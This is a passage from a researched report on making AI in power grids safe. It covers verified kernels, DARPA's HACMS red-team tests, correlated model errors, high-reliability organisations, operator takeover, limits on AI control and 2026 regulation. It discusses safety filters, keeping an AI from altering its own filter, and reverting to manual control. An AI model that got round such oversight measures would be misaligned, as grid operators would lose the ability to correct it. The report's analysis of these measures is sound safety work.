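The proof compares the program with a specification, which defines for every request what the kernel should do. Call a state of the specification a, and a matching state of the real program c. The researchers proved that

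if a matches c, and the program moves from c to c′, then the specification allows a move from a to some a′ that matches c′

The starting states match and each step preserves the match, so the states still match after any number of steps. The proof therefore covers every sequence of requests, including ones that attackers have not yet devised. It rules out buffer overflows and several other common errors, because the specification contains no such behaviour.

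The team also proved that a program can use or change only what seL4 permits, and that engineers can configure the kernel so that information does not leak between programs. They also showed that the machine code matches the source code, so a faulty compiler (the program that translates source code into machine code) cannot introduce an error.

All this was expensive. Fisher and colleagues report that designing and writing the kernel took two person-years and proving it correct took 11 more, with another nine for research on the tools. The proof has 48 lines for every line of code. Other projects have needed less:

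| Verified program | Size | Effort | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 10,000 lines of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 person-years | Messages take 10% longer than in a comparable kernel |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 lines of code and proof | 3 person-years | Compiled programs run 7–12% slower than with standard optimisation |
| FSCQ file system | 24,000 lines of code and proof | Under 5 person-years | 80% of the speed of a simple unverified system |
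| Quark web browser | 5,500 lines of code and proof | Half a person-year | 24% overhead |

Apart from seL4 and CompCert, the projects in the table are research prototypes, so the table may understate the work a finished product would take. At seL4's rate, proving a million lines of control-room software correct would take about 1,100 person-years. In 2006, researchers estimated that there were fewer than 5,000 experts in these methods worldwide.

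AI could greatly reduce the work such proofs take, and ARIA's turn to cybersecurity is based partly on the hope that it will. If AI did 90% of the proof work on a kernel like seL4, the total effort would fall from 13 person-years to about three. Most of the remaining work would be design and programming. People would also have to check that the specification is right, which is hard for a kernel because no one can write down its correct behaviour concisely. A compiler's specification is easier to check, since the translated program only has to do what the original did.

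### A helicopter under attack

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether such proofs stop real attackers. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) hired professional hackers and gave them six weeks with several vehicles and their documentation and source code. The hackers found serious flaws in every vehicle. For example, they could take over a small quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer.

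Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in programming languages that rule out memory errors. They proved that the software would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The hackers got another six weeks but could not break in.

The second round included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two people. Engineers put seL4 on its mission computer and divided the software into two compartments. One held the verified code that communicated with the ground, and the other held Linux, an ordinary, unverified operating system. This time the hackers started inside the Linux compartment with full administrator rights. In six weeks they could not break out of it or disrupt the flight. In one test on the quadcopter, they attacked from inside their compartment during flight and destroyed the camera software there, but the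 aircraft kept flying normally. A safety pilot on the helicopter noticed no difference in how it handled with the new software.

The hackers knew the whole design and still failed to break in over six weeks, and the proof explains why. The six weeks alone would be weak evidence, because another team might have found a way in. Two of the account's three authors were at DARPA, so it comes from people close to the work.

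For infrastructure, the compartments matter more than the aircraft, because a utility can rarely replace all its software at once. Fisher and colleagues compare the method to strengthening an old building against earthquakes by rebuilding its foundations. Engineers could put a learned controller or an AI agent in one compartment and a safety filter in the other. They could then prove that the system follows Sha's rule that faults in complicated software must not corrupt the simple software, at least for software faults.

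In the last phase of HACMS, engineers built something similar, a verified program that overrode other commands if the helicopter was about to leave a permitted area. Malicious software could not make the helicopter leave that area, whether a disloyal mechanic loaded it or it came already installed on a camera. A grid is harder to protect this way because its limits depend on the state of the whole network, whereas checking the helicopter's limits requires only its position. The closest HACMS came to a power grid was a study of the screens that sailors use to supervise a ship's machinery.

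### Finding flaws or ruling them out

The alternative is to find flaws in existing software and repair them before anyone exploits them. On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, in which 12 large technology companies use AI to do this. POWER reports that Anthropic's model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in code that automated tools had tested five million times.

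If those five million tests had been random and independent, the rule of three would put the chance of triggering the FFmpeg flaw below about one in 1.7 million per test. That would be reassuring if accidents were the only concern, but the model found the flaw, and an attacker with a similar model could have found it too.

These figures come from companies that mostly sell AI, cloud services or security products, so they have an interest in overstating both the danger and the remedy. But a flaw is easy to confirm once found, so the individual discoveries are more credible than the claims about how fast attacks are growing.

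Searching for flaws works on software already in use, but an attacker needs only one flaw that the search missed. Suppose a control system has 100 exploitable flaws, and defenders fix 95. If an attacker has an independent 50% chance of finding each of the other five, the attacker will find at least one 97% of the time. With only one flaw left, the chance is still 50%. A proof can instead rule out every flaw of a particular class.

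Repairs are also slow to reach a grid. POWER notes that substations and power plants often need a planned outage, the vendor's help and a regulator's approval before they can install a patch, which can take months or years. If defenders discover a flaw today, attackers discover it in three months and the repair takes six, the system is exposed for three months. Faster discovery helps only if the repair is installed before attackers find the flaw. AI can't schedule the outage, but it can shorten part of the process, and a Linux maintainer who was sceptical at first has called some AI-written patches good.

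Some tools prove less about a program but take much less work. Facebook's INFER checks each change to a program in under ten minutes and blocks the change until developers deal with what it finds. It proves only that a program avoids two common kinds of error, but it can handle millions of lines of code. A utility's suppliers could use tools like this on most of their software and reserve full proofs for the kernel, the safety filter and the code that checks credentials.

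### What lies outside the proof

CompCert illustrates where a proof's protection ends. In 2011, John Regehr and colleagues reported 325 bugs that they had found in various compilers by feeding them random programs. Some were in CompCert, in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. In the verified middle part, they used six years of computer time and found none of the errors they had found in every other compiler.

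Proofs would not cover much of the equipment on a power grid. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing programs, because it is much easier to write a program and its proof together, but substations and control rooms often run software that is decades old. Isolating an old program in a compartment can help if the program can be moved to a computer that runs a verified kernel. The software in a protective relay with a built-in processor can't be moved this way. Engineers could put a verified gateway in front of the relay, which would block some network attacks but would not protect against a fault already inside the relay.

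HACMS also assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access. The White House's warning could be referring to backdoors in foreign-made chips, which would break the first assumption, and a proof about software gives no protection if the processor does not behave as specified.

Stolen credentials are a more ordinary problem. The HACMS quadcopter rejected any command without the right credentials, but it would have obeyed someone who had stolen them. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, American investigators believed the intruders had obtained legitimate logins beforehand. If so, even flawless software might have carried out their commands.

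Wrong settings cause a similar problem, with or without an attacker. A verified kernel will enforce whatever permissions an engineer gives it, including a mistaken permission for the AI to change its own safety filter. The wind turbines in South Australia cut their output because of a setting that worked as its designers intended. A proof also can't guarantee that data arrives. The quadcopter would always act on any valid message it received, but an attacker could still jam the radio.

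Supporters of verification can still argue that it is worthwhile because, once software flaws are gone, attackers have to steal a password, bribe an employee or tamper with equipment. Fisher and colleagues concentrated on remote attacks because one flaw can let an attacker reach many systems over a wide area, whereas physical attacks on the same scale need far more people and money. By GovAI's analysis, the largest attacks are already hardest to carry out physically. But stolen credentials can also work remotely, and a supplier's login may open the systems of many utilities, so proofs remove only some of the ways to attack on a large scale.

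Basic precautions therefore come first for most utilities, because they are cheap and address weaknesses that no proof covers. The UK government has proposed a minimum level of protection against cyberattacks for every company licensed by the energy regulator Ofgem, whatever its size. Small companies matter out of proportion to their output if they use the same equipment and suppliers as everyone else.

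## Operators, organisations and many AI systems at once

The grid can still fail even if a utility tests its AI controller, puts a safety filter around it and runs it on provably correct software. The controller has to work alongside other companies' controllers and the people in the control room, and testing one component doesn't cover how they all react to each other. In 2003, protective relays spread a blackout even though each one worked as designed.

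### A simulated grid with more and more AI

Tapia and colleagues modelled this problem for RAND as a game between two kinds of company. Generators choose how much power to produce and try to keep their costs down. Aggregators, which supply groups of customers, choose how much load to take on and earn more when their customers use more. All of them pay a heavy penalty if production does not match consumption. In each round, the program picks one company at random and lets it change its choice, unless a simulated communication fault has cut it off. The company picks option a with probability

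P(a) = e^(T × u(a)) / Σ e^(T × u(b))

Here u(a) is the company's gain from option a, the sum covers every option b it considers, and T sets how strongly it favours the better ones. The company is therefore unlikely to choose a bad option, but the probability is never zero.

The researchers tested four versions of what AI might do for a company. AI could let the company consider every possible option instead of only small changes to its present choice, let it act more often, halve its risk of losing communications, or make it more likely to pick the best option. They tested each version with seven mixes of companies, including one mix where one generator and one aggregator had AI and another where twelve of each did. They ran every mix 50 times for 1,000 rounds and scored it by the combined welfare of all the companies, and the best scores were close to zero.

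Problems appeared only with the wider choice of options. With one AI generator and one AI aggregator, the average final score was about −15,000. With three of each, it was about −16,000, and the grid reached it faster. With more AI companies, the grid improved faster still, but in a growing number of runs the score then fell towards about −4.5 million, roughly 300 times as bad. The paper is inconsistent about whether these falls began at six of each or only above six.

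Tapia and colleagues attribute the stability of the other runs to the companies without AI, whose mistakes were small enough for the next company to correct. Suppose a company without AI can change its output by at most 20 megawatts per turn, while one with AI can change it by any amount. If a company with AI makes a 400-megawatt mistake, the companies without AI need 20 correct turns to undo it, and they may make mistakes of their own in the meantime.

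The paper's explanation fits the model better than the one in RAND's popular account of the study, which is that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves. No company in the model tries to interpret another's moves, and the companies differ only in how far they can move.

The result may also have little to do with AI itself. The researchers first reran the original version of the game, in which every company could consider every option and none had AI. Many of those runs fell to the same low level, and none that settled there recovered. The cause therefore seems to be a wide choice of options combined with occasional large mistakes. If a company with AI also made fewer mistakes, it might do less harm, but the researchers report changing only one ability at a time. The rerun did not fully reproduce the original game's published results, and the model does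 not include overloaded lines or cascading failures. The study is a working paper without formal peer review, and the researchers call their conclusions suggestive.

When the AI companies too could make only small changes, the grid's score settled at about −970,000, much better than −4.5 million but far worse than −15,000. Tapia and colleagues think a somewhat looser limit might do better.

### Two copies of one model

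If a controller fails once in 1,000 cases and a utility adds a second one that fails just as often but independently, both will fail together once in a million cases. If the second controller is a copy of the first and receives the same measurements, it can make the same mistake whenever the first does, so both can fail together once in 1,000 cases. Engineers call this a common-mode failure.

Most real pairs of controllers fall between these extremes. If each fails with probability p, and the correlation between their failures is ρ (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always fail together), then

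P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two systems each fail in one of every 1,000 cases, a correlation of only 0.1 between their failures makes them fail together about once in 10,000 cases, 100 times as often as if their failures were independent.

The difficult inputs that Littlewood and Strigini warned about can produce a correlation of this size even between controllers that share no code, data or supplier. Suppose 1% of conditions are hard, and each controller fails in 10% of those, independently of the other, and never fails otherwise. Each controller then fails in one case in 1,000. Both fail together in 1% of the hard conditions, which is again one case in 10,000.

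Some of the best measurements of shared errors come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. A utility that buys its main controller and its backup from different suppliers may therefore get much less independence than it expects.

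Correlated errors also weaken voting. For n models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent models is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, which by its formula makes ten copies equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. By the same formula, those three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

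*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such figures depend on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. If some questions are hard for every model, the models will agree more often than a simple calculation predicts, even if nothing links them. This is a fair objection to blaming a shared supplier or shared training data, but a simultaneous failure still leaves a grid operator without either controller, whatever the cause. The cause does affect the remedy, because a second supplier can protect against a bug in the first one's software but not against a storm that neither supplier's controller can handle. A backup that follows fixed rules based on physics would probably share fewer weaknesses with a learned controller, though engineers would still have to test the two together.

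### Whether accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have catastrophic accidents however well people run them. He wrote it partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains that his prediction concerns hazardous systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system affect each other in ways nobody planned. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly that there is little time to intervene. A power grid has both properties. Perrow attributed some disasters to serious management failures instead.

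AI could make a grid worse on both counts. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), warns that AI usually makes the overall system more complex. It can also couple actions more tightly, raising the risk of cascading failure. If Perrow is right, extra monitors and backups may not solve this, because they too can interact unexpectedly. Loosening the connections between systems, or leaving AI out of the most dangerous ones, would be safer.

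Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others approached the subject from the opposite direction. They studied how some organisations run nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and power grids with very few accidents. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, lists five habits of these high-reliability organisations:

| Habit | What people do |
|---|---|
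| Preoccupation with failure | Study every near miss, and treat a lack of failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough |
| Reluctance to simplify | Bring in people with different training, who will explain the same event differently |
| Sensitivity to operations | Keep a small group that always knows the state of the system and checks for unexplained behaviour |
| Commitment to resilience | Practise improvising and forming new teams for surprises |
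| Flexible structure | Let anyone raise an alarm and halt operations, and pass warnings to whoever has the expertise |

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes how such organisations respond to Perrow's problem. People on site make the decisions, which loosens the coupling, while shared training and culture keep everyone working towards the same goals. An AI that controlled a whole region from one place would remove much of this local judgement. Giving every district its own copy of the same model would not restore it, because the copies could all misjudge a situation in the same way.

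Dietterich draws three lessons for AI. First, the people and the AI should form a high-reliability organisation, with software that looks for near misses, combines diverse models and helps its operators improvise. Second, society should not deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot reach high reliability. Third, the AI should monitor the people it works with for overconfidence or inattention, and be able to halt operations.

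His example for the second lesson is the use of face recognition by the police in South Wales. Over 15 deployments, the system found 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. Officers with time to check each alarm could cope with this error rate, but an officer with a body camera who is facing someone believed to be armed could not. By the same reasoning, a tool that is safe for a grid's planning department might be unsafe in a control room during an emergency.

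The third lesson doesn't apply well to a power grid, where halting operations would cause a blackout. Following it would also give the AI a new way to cause harm if it misjudged the staff. It would be safer to let the AI call in a second operator or notify a supervisor.

The two schools disagree less than they seem to, because Perrow claims that an accident will happen eventually, not that it will happen soon. If a grid has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 63%. If better habits cut the annual chance to 0.1%, the chance over a century falls to about 10%. An accident would still happen eventually, but the lower risk would matter a great deal to the people who rely on the grid. However, the evidence that these habits cause safety is limited, because researchers chose organisations with good records, and when accidents are very rare, a good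 record may be partly luck.

### Time to take over

Human oversight protects a grid only if operators can notice a problem, understand it and act before the damage is done. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Operators had only seconds to act in the South Australian blackout and about a minute in the Iberian one. In Ohio they had an hour but did not know they needed to act, so more time would help only if operators also had an accurate picture of the grid.

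These were failures of ordinary equipment, so they show how little time people might have to take over from an AI, but not how well they would do it. A more direct test would put control-room staff in a simulator, let an AI run the grid for hours and then make the AI fail without warning. Researchers could compare these staff with others who had run the grid themselves throughout.

Taking over also becomes harder as the AI improves. An operator who once dealt with 100 disturbances a year will deal with only one if an AI handles the other 99, and that one will probably be among the hardest. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually. It recommends teaching them how to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as separate voltage readings or what they can see and hear, and what to do if the output is wrong. *Developing a Quantitative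 Resiliency Approach* (2026) gives another reason to keep these skills: human operators supply much of the flexibility a complex system needs to recover.

Requiring an operator to approve an AI system's recommendations is easier than requiring them to take over from it, but it can also fail. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing published by the International Society of Automation (ISA), describes a fictional operator who manages electric-car charging. His AI assistant recommends a charging limit based on a machine-learning forecast. The forecast is wrong, but he approves the limit without live data that would reveal the mistake. The chargers then overload a local power line and cause an outage. According to the briefing, an automatic check against live grid measurements could have prevented it.

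### Limits on what AI may control

If operators often can't take over in time, a utility could prioritise resilience over making its AI more robust. It would accept that the AI will sometimes fail, restrict what the AI may control, and prepare to limit the damage and recover.

The ISA briefing proposes such limits. Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of the grid-standards body NERC, led the research with a working group of companies that supply industrial control systems. The briefing is not an official ISA position. It sets out "bright-line" criteria based on how serious a failure of the controlled system would be:

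| Controlled system | Generative AI | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest criticality, where a failure could cause a cascading outage | Advises, and a person decides | May act alone |
| Medium criticality | Advises, and a person decides | May act alone |
| Lowest criticality | May take limited actions alone | May act alone |

The briefing draws the line between the highest and medium levels, although its table requires a human decision at both.

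The suppliers justify this difference by pointing to determinism. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can test it and expect the same behaviour later. Generative AI may answer the same question differently each time. This is a good reason to keep language models away from circuit breakers, but it doesn't make other machine learning trustworthy. A neural network that mistakes a certain picture of a school bus for an ostrich will do so every time. Developers can also turn down much of the randomness in language models, which would make them more predictable but not more accurate. Jim's outage began with a wrong forecast from the kind of machine learning that the criteria allow to act alone.

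*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a different limit. It advises against deploying AI where shutting it down would be extremely costly or infeasible, and gives critical infrastructure as an example. An advantage of this limit is that it applies to every kind of AI. But how disruptive a shutdown would be depends partly on whether the utility has kept its conventional controls and trained staff. A utility that still has them can switch the AI off with little disruption, while one that has given them up to save money may have to leave a faulty AI running. A utility could test whether it can manage without the AI by switching it off for a few hours on a mild day with plenty of reserves. Doing this regularly would also give operators practice.

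CISA similarly recommends that any process using AI should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before they switch back. They should also negotiate contracts that let them disable AI features built into equipment they buy.

More dispersed generation could limit the damage when other safeguards fail. Suppose a town uses 100 megawatts, of which its hospital, water pumps and telephone masts need 10. Local solar panels and batteries that can supply 12 megawatts could keep those essential services running, as long as the town can separate from the grid and disconnect everything else. This works whether the grid failed because of an AI, a storm or a cyberattack. But a single fault must not be able to disable all the local equipment, as a bad update could if one company's software managed every battery in the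 region.

### What the limits would cost

Strict limits can also make a grid less resilient, for instance by ruling out the building software that increased energy reserves in RAND's European model. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the Texas grid operator ERCOT expects machine learning to help its staff make faster, better-informed decisions at critical moments. NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, submitted to the US Department of Energy, also focuses on how AI could support reliability.

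The ISA working group's criteria would allow most of these uses, because they let AI advise people at every level. Clear limits might even encourage adoption. The briefing says companies hesitate to invest because regulators have given them little guidance.

The better objection to relying on people is speed, because grid frequency can fall too fast for anyone to approve a response. For fast disturbances, the choice is therefore between simple automation, such as governors and relays, and learned automation. Simple automation is easier to test and has a long record, but it can be designed for a different problem from the one that occurs, as load shedding was in Spain and Portugal. A learned controller might recognise a wider range of emergencies, but tests would first have to confirm this, including on emergencies missing from its training.

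This suggests dividing the work by the time available. A person can review an AI's plan for tomorrow's generators and compare it with a conventional calculation, but an AI that must respond within a second needs limits that engineers set beforehand, because nobody can review its response in time. Tapia and colleagues' simulations suggest restricting how far each company's AI can move in one step, because other companies can correct small mistakes. The limit must not be too tight, since a battery that may change its output by only 1% at a time would help little after the sudden loss of a power station.

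### Rules and advice in late 2026

The European Union has the most direct legal requirements, but they do not apply yet. Its AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Developers of such systems will have to manage risks, make human oversight possible and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as these, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

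The Act may also cover less of the grid than it seems to. Its preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the system to function, such as water-pressure monitors. A program that schedules a grid's generators might not fit this description, even though its mistakes could cause a blackout.

In December 2025, CISA and its partners published voluntary guidance stating that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The guidance also advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to consider whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI. It acknowledges that current international AI standards mostly concern office and business computing.

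The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still preparing more detailed American guidance. In April 2026, it announced plans for a profile, a set of risk-management practices for operators of critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) says the profile will address deterministic behaviour, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, in which a system loses performance gradually instead of failing all at once. Its examples include robots with fail-safe controllers and stability software with verifiable guarantees. The profile will build on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which NIST is also revising.

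NERC can go further than NIST because its reliability standards are mandatory for the companies that run the bulk-power system. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC has published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. However, its recent work on standards and alerts includes a good deal about the electricity AI consumes. *Reliability Compliance Update* (Mali, 2026) describes a project on the risks from data centres and other large computing loads. NERC (2026) also scheduled an alert on large loads for 4 May, with 30 questions for grid companies to answer by 3 August. This work could help prevent sudden losses of demand like the one in Virginia in July, but it does not limit what an AI may control.

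American rules are also poorly suited to preventing common-mode failures because they tend to apply to the wrong companies. According to the ISA briefing, sector regulators can usually bind the owners and operators of infrastructure but not their equipment suppliers. Fifty utilities could all follow the rules and still buy the same flawed controller. The EU's Act places duties on developers, who are closer to the source of such flaws, but a developer could meet those duties and still sell one model to every utility.

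To manage this risk, a regulator would need to know which companies use which systems. Otherwise, it cannot tell how many utilities would lose their controllers at once if a widely used model failed. RAND Europe says information on where and how infrastructure operators use AI is currently limited. Its *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* describes a project with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) to develop a way of tracking this use. The researchers are studying energy and water in detail, with additional work on food and telecommunications. Their framework will cover how much each sector depends on AI, what could make that dependence dangerous (such as reliance on a few suppliers or the loss of manual skills), and how well organisations have prepared.
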